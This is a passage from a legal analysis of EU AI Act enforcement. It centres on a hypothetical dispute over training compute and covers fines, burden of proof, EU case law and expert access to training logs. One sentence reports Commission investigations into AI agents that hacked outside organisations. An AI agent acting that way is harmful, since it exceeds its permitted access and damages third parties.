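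**Interim measures.** Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that points at first sight to an infringement, and it must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A log showing 44% more compute than the provider declared might be enough for the prima facie finding, but the Commission would need separate evidence of danger because the discrepancy does not show that the model is about to cause serious damage. A provider could also argue that the Commission could not give itself this power in an implementing regulation, because Article 101 authorises it to lay down only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards".

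Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, a written statement of its case. In a compute dispute, these would have to explain which records the Commission relied on, how it calculated the compute and which duty the provider broke. The provider can ask for access to the Commission's file only after receiving the findings.

**Written observations.** Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to reply "succinctly" and in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each (roughly 35,000 to 40,000 words in total). Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The provider can therefore put logs and spreadsheets in annexes, but must explain what they mean within the 50 pages. The Commission need not consider late submissions, but it can extend the deadline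 if the provider gives reasons before it expires.

The page limit should be enough for most compute disputes, but the deadline is more of a problem. To check the Commission's count in the invented case, outside experts may have to process about 2.6 billion utilisation readings, and they cannot see the Commission's file until the response period has begun. A provider that has already rebuilt its own count from the raw records will be much better prepared than one that waits for the findings.

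If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the case by a decision. It can reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, if a developer won with a doctored log, the Commission could reopen the case after an employee produced the original. It can also reopen a case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

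**Time limits.** The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted under Article 10 from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. The five years restart each time the Commission requests information or access to the model, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The Commission must still impose the fine within ten years, not counting time during which its decision is before the EU courts.

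Suppose a developer sends a false answer on 1 October 2026. The Commission initially has until October 2031 to fine it. If the Office sends another request in September 2030, the deadline moves to September 2035, and no further request can move it beyond October 2036. The Commission may have longer to fine a missed notification, because the failure arguably continues until the provider notifies the Commission of the model or the Commission designates it. The evidence may disappear sooner, since nobody has to keep raw hardware logs for ten years.

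### Settling with the Commission

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a provider may offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without being found to have broken the rules.

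The procedure suits a dispute about safeguards better than one about counting. Article 93 allows commitments only from the provider of a model with systemic risk, and only to reduce a systemic risk. A developer would therefore have to stop insisting that its model is below 10^25 FLOP before it could use the procedure, and a promise to count differently does not reduce any risk. In a realistic settlement, the developer would belatedly notify the Commission of the model and commit to specific evaluations and security measures. The Commission would take the commitments into account in setting any fine, or decide not to seek one.

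For a smaller correction, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that a provider take measures to comply with Article 53, which covers technical documentation. It could ask the provider to correct the compute figure in its documents, and fine the provider for refusing. Article 93 does not list the notification duty in Article 52 among the obligations the Commission can enforce this way.

### No daily penalties for model providers

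Article 10 of the Procedural Regulation refers several times to "fines or periodic penalty payments". Periodic penalty payments are sums that grow each day until a company obeys an order, and regulators often use them to obtain documents. Article 101 of the Act mentions them once, in the sentence on how to set the amount, but it creates only a power to fine.

The Act provides for periodic penalties elsewhere. A 2026 amendment added Article 75c, under which the AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75c*). That power covers the AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model, but not the provider's duties for the model itself. The Commission has drafted a separate procedural regulation for those cases. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing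 Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's safeguards but asks for equal procedural treatment over time limits.

A model provider that withholds its logs therefore risks a single fine, which does not rise automatically with each day of delay. The Commission can count a long delay as an aggravating circumstance, but it must complete a fining case before the provider pays anything. A wealthy provider that expected its logs to prove a more serious infringement might prefer to risk the fine.

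### No oral hearing and no hearing officer

In competition cases, a company that receives the Commission's objections can ask for an oral hearing. A hearing officer, independent of the officials on the case, chairs it. The officer also settles disputes about deadlines and access to documents, and reports on whether the company could exercise its procedural rights. The Commission still decides whether the company broke the law.

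The Procedural Regulation provides for neither a hearing nor a hearing officer. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes "tightly structured defence rights" in the draft that the Commission published in March 2026. The draft allowed only 14 days for written observations, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing. After a public consultation that ended on 9 April, the Commission raised the minimum to 21 days but kept the 50-page limit.

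In that consultation, PPC Land reports, the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that a provider could not contest the Commission's terms for access to its model before having to comply. The association cited the Charter's right to an effective remedy. Its comment concerned model evaluations, but a provider in a fining case has a similar problem. If the provider thinks 21 days are too few for its experts, it has to ask for more time from the institution that set the deadline and is accusing it. In a competition case, it could take the dispute to the hearing officer.

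A hearing would help in a technical dispute because engineers can misunderstand each other for a long time in writing. If the Commission's expert uses hardware utilisation and the provider's expert uses model utilisation, a few questions in person would show why their totals differ. The written procedure gives the provider one reply, after which the Commission can adopt its decision. If officials misread an annex, the provider may find out only when it is fined. A hearing would also let officials question the person who kept the log, which matters when they suspect that someone has altered it.

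In the regulation's third recital, the Commission justifies the written procedure as a way to reconcile efficient and effective proceedings with the right to be heard. Its procedure under the Digital Services Act likewise relies on written observations. A hearing takes weeks to organise, and a model may be obsolete before a slow case ends. Engineers from both sides can also meet earlier, in a structured dialogue, when the Commission can change its mind more easily.

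Early talks are probably a good substitute for a hearing when the dispute is over arithmetic. They are a worse substitute when the Commission suspects deception, because the provider does not see the evidence against it until it receives the preliminary findings, and it is then guaranteed only a written reply. The regulation does not prevent the Commission from inviting the provider's experts to a meeting at that stage, and doing so would be sensible whenever the outcome depends on how to interpret a log. However, a meeting would not replace an independent hearing officer, because the Commission would still rule on complaints about its own deadlines.

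### What false information has cost companies in merger cases

The Commission has not yet fined anyone for false information under the AI Act, but it has done so when reviewing mergers. EU merger law also requires intention or negligence for such a fine, and caps it at 1% of turnover. Three merger cases show how the Commission reasons about technical facts that a company knows far better than officials do.

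In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million over its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. It reduced the fine because Facebook cooperated. It left its approval of the merger in place because it had considered in 2014 what would happen if matching were possible, so Facebook was fined for false information that had not changed the result.

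The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in April 2019 for incorrect information in a merger notification. When the company notified its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades, it said that it was developing no offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. A third party then told the Commission that General Electric was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. The company withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected one within two weeks. The Commission approved the deal but still imposed the fine.

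In May 2021, the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, €7.5 million. Merck had promised to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business to win approval for buying the company. Sigma-Aldrich gave incorrect or misleading information about iCap, an innovation project closely linked to that part. The Commission found three separate infringements, one in the document describing the business and two in answers to information requests.

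These cases suggest that a provider could be fined for reporting a false compute count even if its model proved to be below the threshold, and even if it promptly corrected the count. They also suggest that the fine would be well below the maximum. Facebook's fine was roughly 0.4% of its annual revenue, and General Electric's was about 0.05%. The AI Act's higher limit of 3% allows larger fines, but it covers every infringement by a model provider, and the Commission will probably reserve the largest fines for worse conduct than reporting a wrong figure.

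The Commission still pursues such cases. In July 2025, it opened an investigation into whether the investment firm KKR had supplied incorrect or misleading information when it bought Telecom Italia's fixed-line network. In September 2025, it fined the French companies Eurofield and Unanime Sport €172,000 for an incomplete answer to an information request in an antitrust case about artificial turf. That fine is perhaps the nearest precedent for a developer that leaves a data centre out of its reply.

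### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101, and no dispute over a model's training compute had become public. The cases that have gone furthest concern security. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, the Commission was still gathering information in late November. Gathering information does not require it to open fining proceedings, and it has not announced any.

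The two investigations could still affect compute disputes. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. A developer accused of notifying late could try the same argument, because a model often passes 10^25 FLOP months before it reaches the market. Article 52 makes this difficult, since its two-week deadline runs whether or not the model is on sale.

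## Who must prove what, and how closely the courts check

Some compute disputes will remain unsettled even after the Commission has all the records it can get. The developer may have deleted its training settings, or the best estimate may lie within one percent of the threshold. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle a fact, and the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be to establish a fact.

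The AI Act has no general rule on who bears the burden of proof or how closely courts review the Commission's decisions. The Commission may have to decide whether a model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, whether a model above that threshold nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and whether the provider committed an infringement that deserves a fine. The burden of proof is probably not the same for all three questions, so a developer could lose a challenge to a designation but win a challenge to a fine with the same training log as evidence.

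### Whether the model crossed the threshold

An EU authority that takes a decision against a company normally has to establish the facts behind it. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission first has to show that the model exceeded that threshold.

No court has decided how convincing the Commission's evidence must be. The closest guidance comes from merger control. In CK Telecoms (C-376/20 P), a 2023 case about two British mobile networks, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must show that harm to competition is "more likely than not". Although that test was for a prediction rather than a past fact such as a compute count, the same standard would make sense for a designation, which, like a merger decision, regulates a company without punishing it.

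In the hypothetical case, the developer wins if it can prove full recomputation. It does not have to explain the rest of the gap, because the model would stay just below the threshold even if all of it counted.

Suppose instead that nobody kept the training configuration, so nobody can establish how much recomputation took place. The whole gap of 3.96 × 10^24 is then unexplained, and just over a quarter of it would put the model over the threshold. The EU's General Court dealt with a similar problem about counting shoppers in Zalando v Commission (T-348/23).

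### Zalando's 83 million users

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on its site through a Partner Programme. Only the programme counts as an online platform, because the law covers services that store and publish other people's information.

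On 25 April 2023, the Commission designated Zalando based on a count of more than 83 million users. Zalando did not dispute that this many people used its site, but argued that only about 30 million of them should count. It based that figure on the value of the goods that partners sold, in effect multiplying all users by the partners' share of sales, a little over a third. On its website, Zalando reports a different figure of 27 million customers a month who are directly exposed to partners' products.

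The General Court dismissed the challenge on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), a press release, the judges agreed with Zalando that its own retail business was not a platform. But under the law, everyone exposed to a partner's information counts as a user, and a shopper can see a partner's product without buying it, so sales value was the wrong measure. Some products sold by both Zalando and a partner shared a single page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Since Zalando could not tell the exposed users from the others, the Commission was entitled to treat all 83 million as exposed.

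*Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm A&L Goodbody, adds two points that matter for compute. Zalando could have used a narrower count if it had found a reliable way to make one. It could not excuse itself by saying that the Commission had never laid down a counting method, because the law left the company to choose a reliable method that did not underestimate the total.

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex (2026) lists six grounds, including that the General Court reversed the burden of proof and wrongly presumed that users had been exposed. The appeal (C-724/25 P) appears to be pending. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), an overview updated in October, still lists Zalando among the designated platforms.

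### Charging a developer with its whole cluster

Many developers train models and serve customers on the same chips. If a developer cannot separate the compute used for each, may the Commission count all of the cluster's compute as training compute for the model?

Zalando is a useful starting precedent for the Commission because, under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, a numerical threshold triggers duties meant to control systemic risk, and the company designs the system and holds nearly all the data. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* predicts that the ruling will affect any service that mixes regulated and unregulated activity, such as a streaming site with both licensed music and users' uploads. The rule also has a practical justification, because companies would have a reason not to keep records if missing records always helped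 them.

But the analogy should be limited, because a chip that is answering a customer's query is not also training a model. Someone who visited Zalando to buy the company's own shoes could easily see a partner's shoes on the way, so assuming that all visitors did was at worst a generous guess. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a cluster that performed 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, mostly for customers. Attributing all of the cluster's compute to the model would overstate its training compute tenfold. In Zalando's case, the overstatement was about threefold even on the company's lowest figure.

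A narrower version of the rule is easier to defend. The Commission would first use job names, dates or invoices to show which work plausibly belonged to the model. If the developer could not separate out the parts of that work that the guidelines exclude, the Commission would count them too. The log in the invented case satisfies the first step because it records chips "working on the project". If the training configuration is missing, the developer cannot separate out recomputation, just as Zalando could not separate out its retail customers. The Commission could then count the full 1.296 × 10^25 and designate the model.

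The developer could still estimate what to exclude, but the estimate should measure compute. Splitting the cluster's work by budget or number of staff would probably fail for the same reason as Zalando's sales figures. The training code, or a short run on the same chips with the same software, would be much better evidence.

A developer might also object that the Commission's counting rules appear only in guidelines. The General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) gives this objection a little support. The court annulled the decision setting TikTok's supervisory fee because the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation. It kept the fee in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake. Article 53 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to calculate compute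 for technical documentation but, unlike the rule on fees, does not require it to. A developer can therefore argue that another sound method is just as lawful, but after Zalando it can hardly argue that it had no duty to count properly.

Both judgments concern status and fees. Neither allows the Commission to fine a company because of what the company could not disprove.

### Above the threshold, but not a systemic risk

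A provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP bears the burden of proof if it wants to avoid the extra duties. Under Article 52(2), it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to demonstrate that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

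The EU legislature took much of this wording from the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms called gatekeepers. That law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds for value and number of users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, passed them, with a market value above €75 billion and 125 million TikTok users in the EU in 2022. It argued that it was still not a gatekeeper because its EU turnover was low, most of its value came from China, and its users were also on other social networks. The Commission rejected these arguments without a full investigation and designated the company a gatekeeper in September 2023.

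In the General Court's *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) (T-1077/23), ByteDance argued that the Commission had demanded too much proof, and that doubts, or evidence that pointed at first sight to a different result, should be enough to open an investigation. The court disagreed. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high, and that a company must call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". It did not require ByteDance to disprove the presumption conclusively. It also held that a company may use arguments not expressed in figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumption.

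ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P), and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, notes that Biondi kept the test of high plausibility, which is stricter than ByteDance wanted but less strict than the near-certainty that the law's wording seemed to require. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court.

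Verfassungsblog (2024) criticised the General Court's judgment for limiting companies' rights of defence by combining a reversed burden of proof with a demanding standard. But a company knows its own business better than the Commission does, and companies have rebutted the presumption in practice. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a report on the May 2026 hearing, recalls that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser at once. The Commission also decided not to designate Microsoft's Bing and Apple's iMessage after investigating them.

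It is uncertain how far the test applies to AI models. Article 52 omits the word "manifestly", which suggests a lower standard. But it also has no intermediate investigation stage, and the provider must demonstrate that there is no systemic risk, which takes more than raising a serious question about it. The courts would probably require at least a high degree of plausibility.

The argument could be a good one for the developer in the invented case. A model that barely passes 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is likely to be well behind the most advanced models, which are the yardstick for high-impact capabilities. Benchmark results and low user numbers would support the point. The difficulty is the word "exceptionally". With tens of models reaching the threshold, most will be some distance from the frontier, so most providers could make the same argument and it would be hard to call their cases exceptional.

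Timing is also a problem, because Article 52(2) calls for the arguments "with its notification", and this developer did not notify the Commission because it believed it was below the threshold. A cautious developer in its position could notify under protest, maintaining that the count is below 10^25 and arguing in the alternative that the model poses no systemic risk. It should include all its evidence, because in ByteDance the General Court refused to consider any argument against the presumption unless the company had first put it to the Commission.

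### When the Commission wants to impose a fine

A developer facing a fine is presumed innocent under Article 48 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In competition law, Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 also puts the burden of proving an infringement on the authority that alleges it. The AI Act has no such article, but the Charter still applies, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover is severe enough for the courts to treat it as a punishment.

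In competition cases, the Commission must produce evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. If the judges still have doubts, they must rule for the company. The Court of Justice applied that principle to fines in Hüls (C-199/92 P), a 1999 cartel case.

The developer cannot just suggest a possible error and wait for the Commission to disprove it, though. E.ON Energie (C-89/11 P) is the most useful precedent because the evidence was also a kind of automatic record. In May 2006, Commission inspectors sealed a room overnight at the energy company's Munich offices. The seal was a plastic sticker designed to show "VOID" if removed, and in the morning the word was visible. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million. The company said that the sticker was too old and that a cleaning product or vibrations might have affected it.

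In 2012, the Court of Justice upheld the fine. Once the Commission has evidence that is sufficient in principle, the company must prove both that the circumstance it relies on existed and that this circumstance casts doubt on the evidence. The only exception is where the Commission's own conduct has made such proof impossible.

In the hypothetical case, a log of raw hardware FLOP does not meet the first condition. If nobody knows how much of the total was recomputation, the count could fall on either side of the threshold. The Commission could probably designate the model by analogy with Zalando, but it could not fine the developer for failing to notify. It might still have a case over the technical documentation, since a developer that cannot support its compute figure may not have documented it properly.

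The standard of proof can also change the winner. Suppose that the records prove full recomputation, and that the whole remainder was a later round of training of the same model, so that it counts. The only doubt is about the utilisation reading, which has a standard error of 5% of its value. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, and leaving aside any rounding of the total, the results are as follows:

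| Utilisation reading | Best estimate of the count (FLOP) | Chance that it exceeds 10^25 | Likely winner on designation | Likely winner on a fine for not notifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.96 × 10^24 | 48% | Developer | Developer |
| 50.5% | 1.009 × 10^25 | 55% | Commission | Developer |
| 55% | 1.126 × 10^25 | 96% | Commission | Commission, if it also proves negligence or intent |

The EU courts do not express either standard as a percentage, and a judge might well be reluctant to uphold a designation on a 55% chance. But the Commission would have met its burden under a test of "more likely than not".

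### What a hardware log is worth as evidence

In Dalmine (C-407/04 P), a 2007 case about a cartel in steel tubes, the Court of Justice held that EU courts must assess evidence only by its reliability, whatever its kind. It also held that the Commission may rely on a document while protecting the person who supplied it. An employee's leaked log is therefore admissible, though it will carry more weight if invoices or job records agree with it.

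English criminal law has a more specific rule, and its history shows the risk of trusting computer records too readily. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes the courts' presumption that a computer producing evidence was working correctly at the time, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000 the rule was nearly the reverse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on such evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

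The presumption helped cause one of the worst miscarriages of justice in modern English history. The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. More than 900 of them were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). A High Court case later proved that errors in Horizon had produced losses that never happened (Computer Weekly). Parliament quashed the convictions by a special Act in May 2024.

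In theory, the subpostmasters could have rebutted the presumption. The EWI, a British institute for expert witnesses, explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the burden of proof moves to whoever relies on its output. But the subpostmasters could not examine Horizon, and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about the faults. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, therefore argues that the prosecution and the software's developers should bear the burden from the start.

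Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on the presumption from January to April 2025. In September 2026, the government's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

Developers in compute disputes are usually in a stronger position than the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases. A developer that owns its data centre controls the monitoring software, has the maintenance records and can rerun a test, so it is fair to ask it to prove a specific fault, as the Court of Justice asked E.ON. A developer whose log comes from a cloud company is closer to the subpostmasters' position. It may have no access to the software that produced the figures, and the cloud company may not want to admit to errors in its billing. In that case, the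 Commission should establish that the system was reliable before relying on its figures.

The ministry has proposed that any reform cover only evidence that software generates, and exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Hardware logs contain both. A job's start time is close to a plain recording. Average utilisation is calculated, and somebody had to decide what to measure, how often, and what to do about missing readings. The record of which model a job belonged to may be only a label that an engineer typed. A court could reasonably trust a log's start times and still ask for proof of its utilisation figures.

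There is nonetheless a good case for giving more weight to signed records from calibrated instruments. A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since it was signed, and calibration compares an instrument's readings with a known quantity. People pay electricity bills based on meters that have passed such checks, without asking the supplier to prove every month that the meter works. The ministry also worries that cases would take longer if the prosecution had to prove that every device was working correctly. If a log has a valid signature and the instrument was recently calibrated, the developer should have to show a specific fault. Otherwise, the Commission should have to show why the log is reliable.

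Even so, a signed log can be authentic but wrong, for example if the software measured "busy" time and recorded it as utilisation. Calibration can decide a close case either way. In the invented case, with full recomputation and the remainder counted, if the monitoring tool reads 2% too high, the true count is about 9.7 × 10^24 and the developer would win. If it reads 2% too low, the true count is about 1.02 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold.

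### What the EU courts can change

A provider can challenge a designation or a fine before the General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. For a designation, the judges can only annul the decision or leave it in place, not replace the Commission's compute figure with their own. If they found that the Commission had wrongly counted recomputation, they would annul the designation, and the Commission could adopt a new one based on a corrected count.

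Not every mistake leads to annulment. In ByteDance, according to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court found that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss the company's low EU turnover as irrelevant, but upheld the designation because the argument would not have changed the result. By the same reasoning, a provider whose model is at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would gain nothing by proving that the Commission had overcounted by a tenth.

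Judges have more power over fines. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can replace a fine with the amount it considers right. In 2022, the General Court used the same power in competition law to cut Google's fine over the Android operating system from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. The recalculation is one of the issues in Google's appeal, which Advocate General Kokott examined in *Google and Alphabet v Commission* (2025). The court can also increase fines, as it did in 2007 when it raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF by €54,000.

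The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of the fine, but they review the finding of an infringement for legality. In that review, they have traditionally given the Commission some discretion in complex economic or technical assessments. Tetra Laval (C-12/03 P), a 2005 case, concerned the Commission's decision to block a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion, but held that judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it supports the conclusions.

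In KME (C-272/09 P), a 2011 judgment about a copper tube cartel, a fined company argued that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal but said that judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

Courts would defer little to the Commission on most parts of a compute dispute. Judges can fully check how many chips ran and for how long, because these are questions of fact. They also decide for themselves whether generating synthetic data counts as training, because that is a question of law. The Commission would have more latitude in deciding whether a model's capabilities or reach make it a systemic risk under Annex XIII, because that requires judging several uncertain factors together. A provider that wants the courts to review the Commission's decision closely is therefore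 better off if the Commission relied on the compute count alone.

How much detail judges may demand is in dispute. In September 2024, the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over contracts for its AdSense advertising service. In November 2026, Advocate General Kokott advised the Court of Justice that the annulment was a mistake. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine* that Kokott thinks the judges wrongly demanded a check of each contract, but also that the fine must be reduced. If the Court agrees, the Commission might be able to prove a compute total from the records as a whole, even if it could not verify every job. That would help it most where a training run was spread over thousands of jobs and several sites.

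### Experts for the judges

Under the General Court's rules of procedure, judges who cannot follow the engineering can commission their own expert report and set the questions it must answer. EU judges seldom do this in competition cases and usually rely on the parties' reports and on questions at the hearing.

The best-known exception is Woodpulp (C-89/85 and others). The Commission fined wood pulp producers in 1984, partly because they had announced similar prices at similar times, which it took as proof of coordination. The Court of Justice commissioned two expert reports. The experts concluded that the normal working of the market was a more plausible explanation, and in 1993 the Court annulled most of the decision.

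An unexplained gap between a log and a declaration can be mistaken for concealment when the cause is recomputation or work repeated after crashes. An expert appointed by the court could rerun part of the training on the same type of chip, or check which measure of utilisation each side had used. This would be worth the time if the parties disagreed about how to define utilisation, but it would help little if they disagreed about whether a second data centre exists, because the expert could examine only the evidence that the parties had already found.

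In Knauf Gips (C-407/08 P), a 2010 plasterboard cartel case, the Court of Justice held that no EU rule bars a company from contesting the facts of an infringement in court if it did not contest them before the Commission. So a developer challenging a fine could present a new recount of its training compute, but under ByteDance it could not present new arguments that its model poses no systemic risk.

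### Challenging the threshold itself

A developer could accept the compute count but argue that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is unlawful because it measures danger so poorly. EU law allows a company to make this argument when it challenges a decision that applies the threshold.

Amazon made a similar argument against the threshold of 45 million users, and the General Court rejected it in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). Amazon said that online shops do not create systemic risks, and that the legislature should have used case-by-case criteria or a presumption that companies could rebut. The court replied that it would overturn the legislature's choice only if it were manifestly inappropriate, and that the alternatives would have been slower and costlier to apply. A challenge to the compute threshold would be weaker, because Article 52(2) already gives AI providers the chance of rebuttal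 that Amazon said it lacked.

### Delay

Zalando waited 28 months from its designation to the General Court's judgment, and Amazon nearly 31. If the Commission designated a model in December 2026 and the case took as long as Zalando's, the judgment would come in April 2029, before any appeal. Cases over fines can take longer. The Commission imposed the AdSense fine in March 2019, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on it when Kokott gave her opinion more than seven years later.

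The General Court also has a faster, expedited procedure. ByteDance used it to obtain a judgment in just over ten months, but had to shorten its application and give up some of its arguments. The procedure would suit a developer with a single legal point, such as whether synthetic data counts, but one that needs the court to examine billions of utilisation readings would find it much harder to fit its case into the shorter format.

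A court challenge does not suspend a designation, so the provider must comply while the case is pending. The provider can ask for interim measures, but these are hard to get. The General Court refused them to ByteDance in February 2024. In September 2023, the court's president suspended one of Amazon's duties, the publication of a database of its advertisements. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed that order six months later, 20 months before the judgment in the main case.

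## Independent experts and their access to the evidence

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, long before a case reaches court and judges can appoint an expert. It appears not to have announced any such evaluation by early December 2026.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate models classified as having systemic risk to investigate EU-wide systemic risks. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

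The compliance ground suits a compute dispute better than the systemic-risk ground. If a developer reports training compute below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated the model, using the systemic-risk ground would mean assuming the fact in dispute. To use the compliance ground, the Office has to request the records first and be able to explain why the response was not enough. Missing training settings or job records that contradict the cloud bills would be good reasons.

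### Whether access to the model includes the training logs

The Commission obtains access through a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. Article 2 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation lists the kinds of access it may order. In the invented case, they would help to different degrees:

| Access | What it would show about compute |
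|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Almost nothing, since it only lets experts use the model |
| Model weights | That there are 100 billion parameters, but not how many tokens the developer trained them on |
| Source code | Whether recomputation was switched on, if the code includes the training programs |
| Infrastructure used for hosting the model | Little, unless the developer trained the model on the same machines |
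| The access that employees have | Possibly the job records, utilisation readings and token counts |

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed a similar list in the draft because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access. A dispute over training logs is still possible, because hosting normally means running the finished model for its users, and the 6,000 chips that trained it may have been in use on another project for months.

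The Commission could reply that the list is not exhaustive and that a training engineer can open the job records. Article 2 also entitles the Commission to all the elements of the model that it needs for the purposes of Article 92, which include checking compliance. Compliance includes notifying the Commission when required, and that requirement depends on compute.

The developer's best answer is that Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model", and an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, describes a model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, and does not mention records of its development. It also excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so the developer could refuse access to a run it abandoned before release.

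A court would probably allow access to the training code, because Article 92 names source code. Access to raw logs is less certain. The Commission does not need Article 92 to obtain existing records, since it can demand them under Article 91 and pass them to its experts.

The argument matters most when the Commission suspects that records are missing. Under Article 91, the developer chooses what to export, and the Commission has no power of inspection. Giving an expert an engineer's login would be the closest substitute, because the expert could search the job database and might find a second data centre that the export left out.

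### How the Commission chooses its experts

Under Article 4 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can set up a standing list of experts through an open call, then appoint people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement. In a compute dispute, appointing experts from the list or the panel would be quickest. Procurement would suit hiring a company that has its own chips and could repeat part of the training.

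All these experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Article 3 requires the Commission to take into account any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with others. The Commission must also consider earlier evaluations for the Commission and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission could appoint an engineer who left a developer eight months ago if it weighed that fact and still considered the engineer independent.

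Uuk compares the draft unfavourably with the rules of two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare their interests from the past five years, including research funding and seats on advisory bodies. The draft required no declaration of interests. The final regulation requires one, but does not expressly mention research funding or free computing time. A university group that trains its models on chips donated by an AI developer might therefore count as independent, unless the Commission treats the chips as shared "resources".

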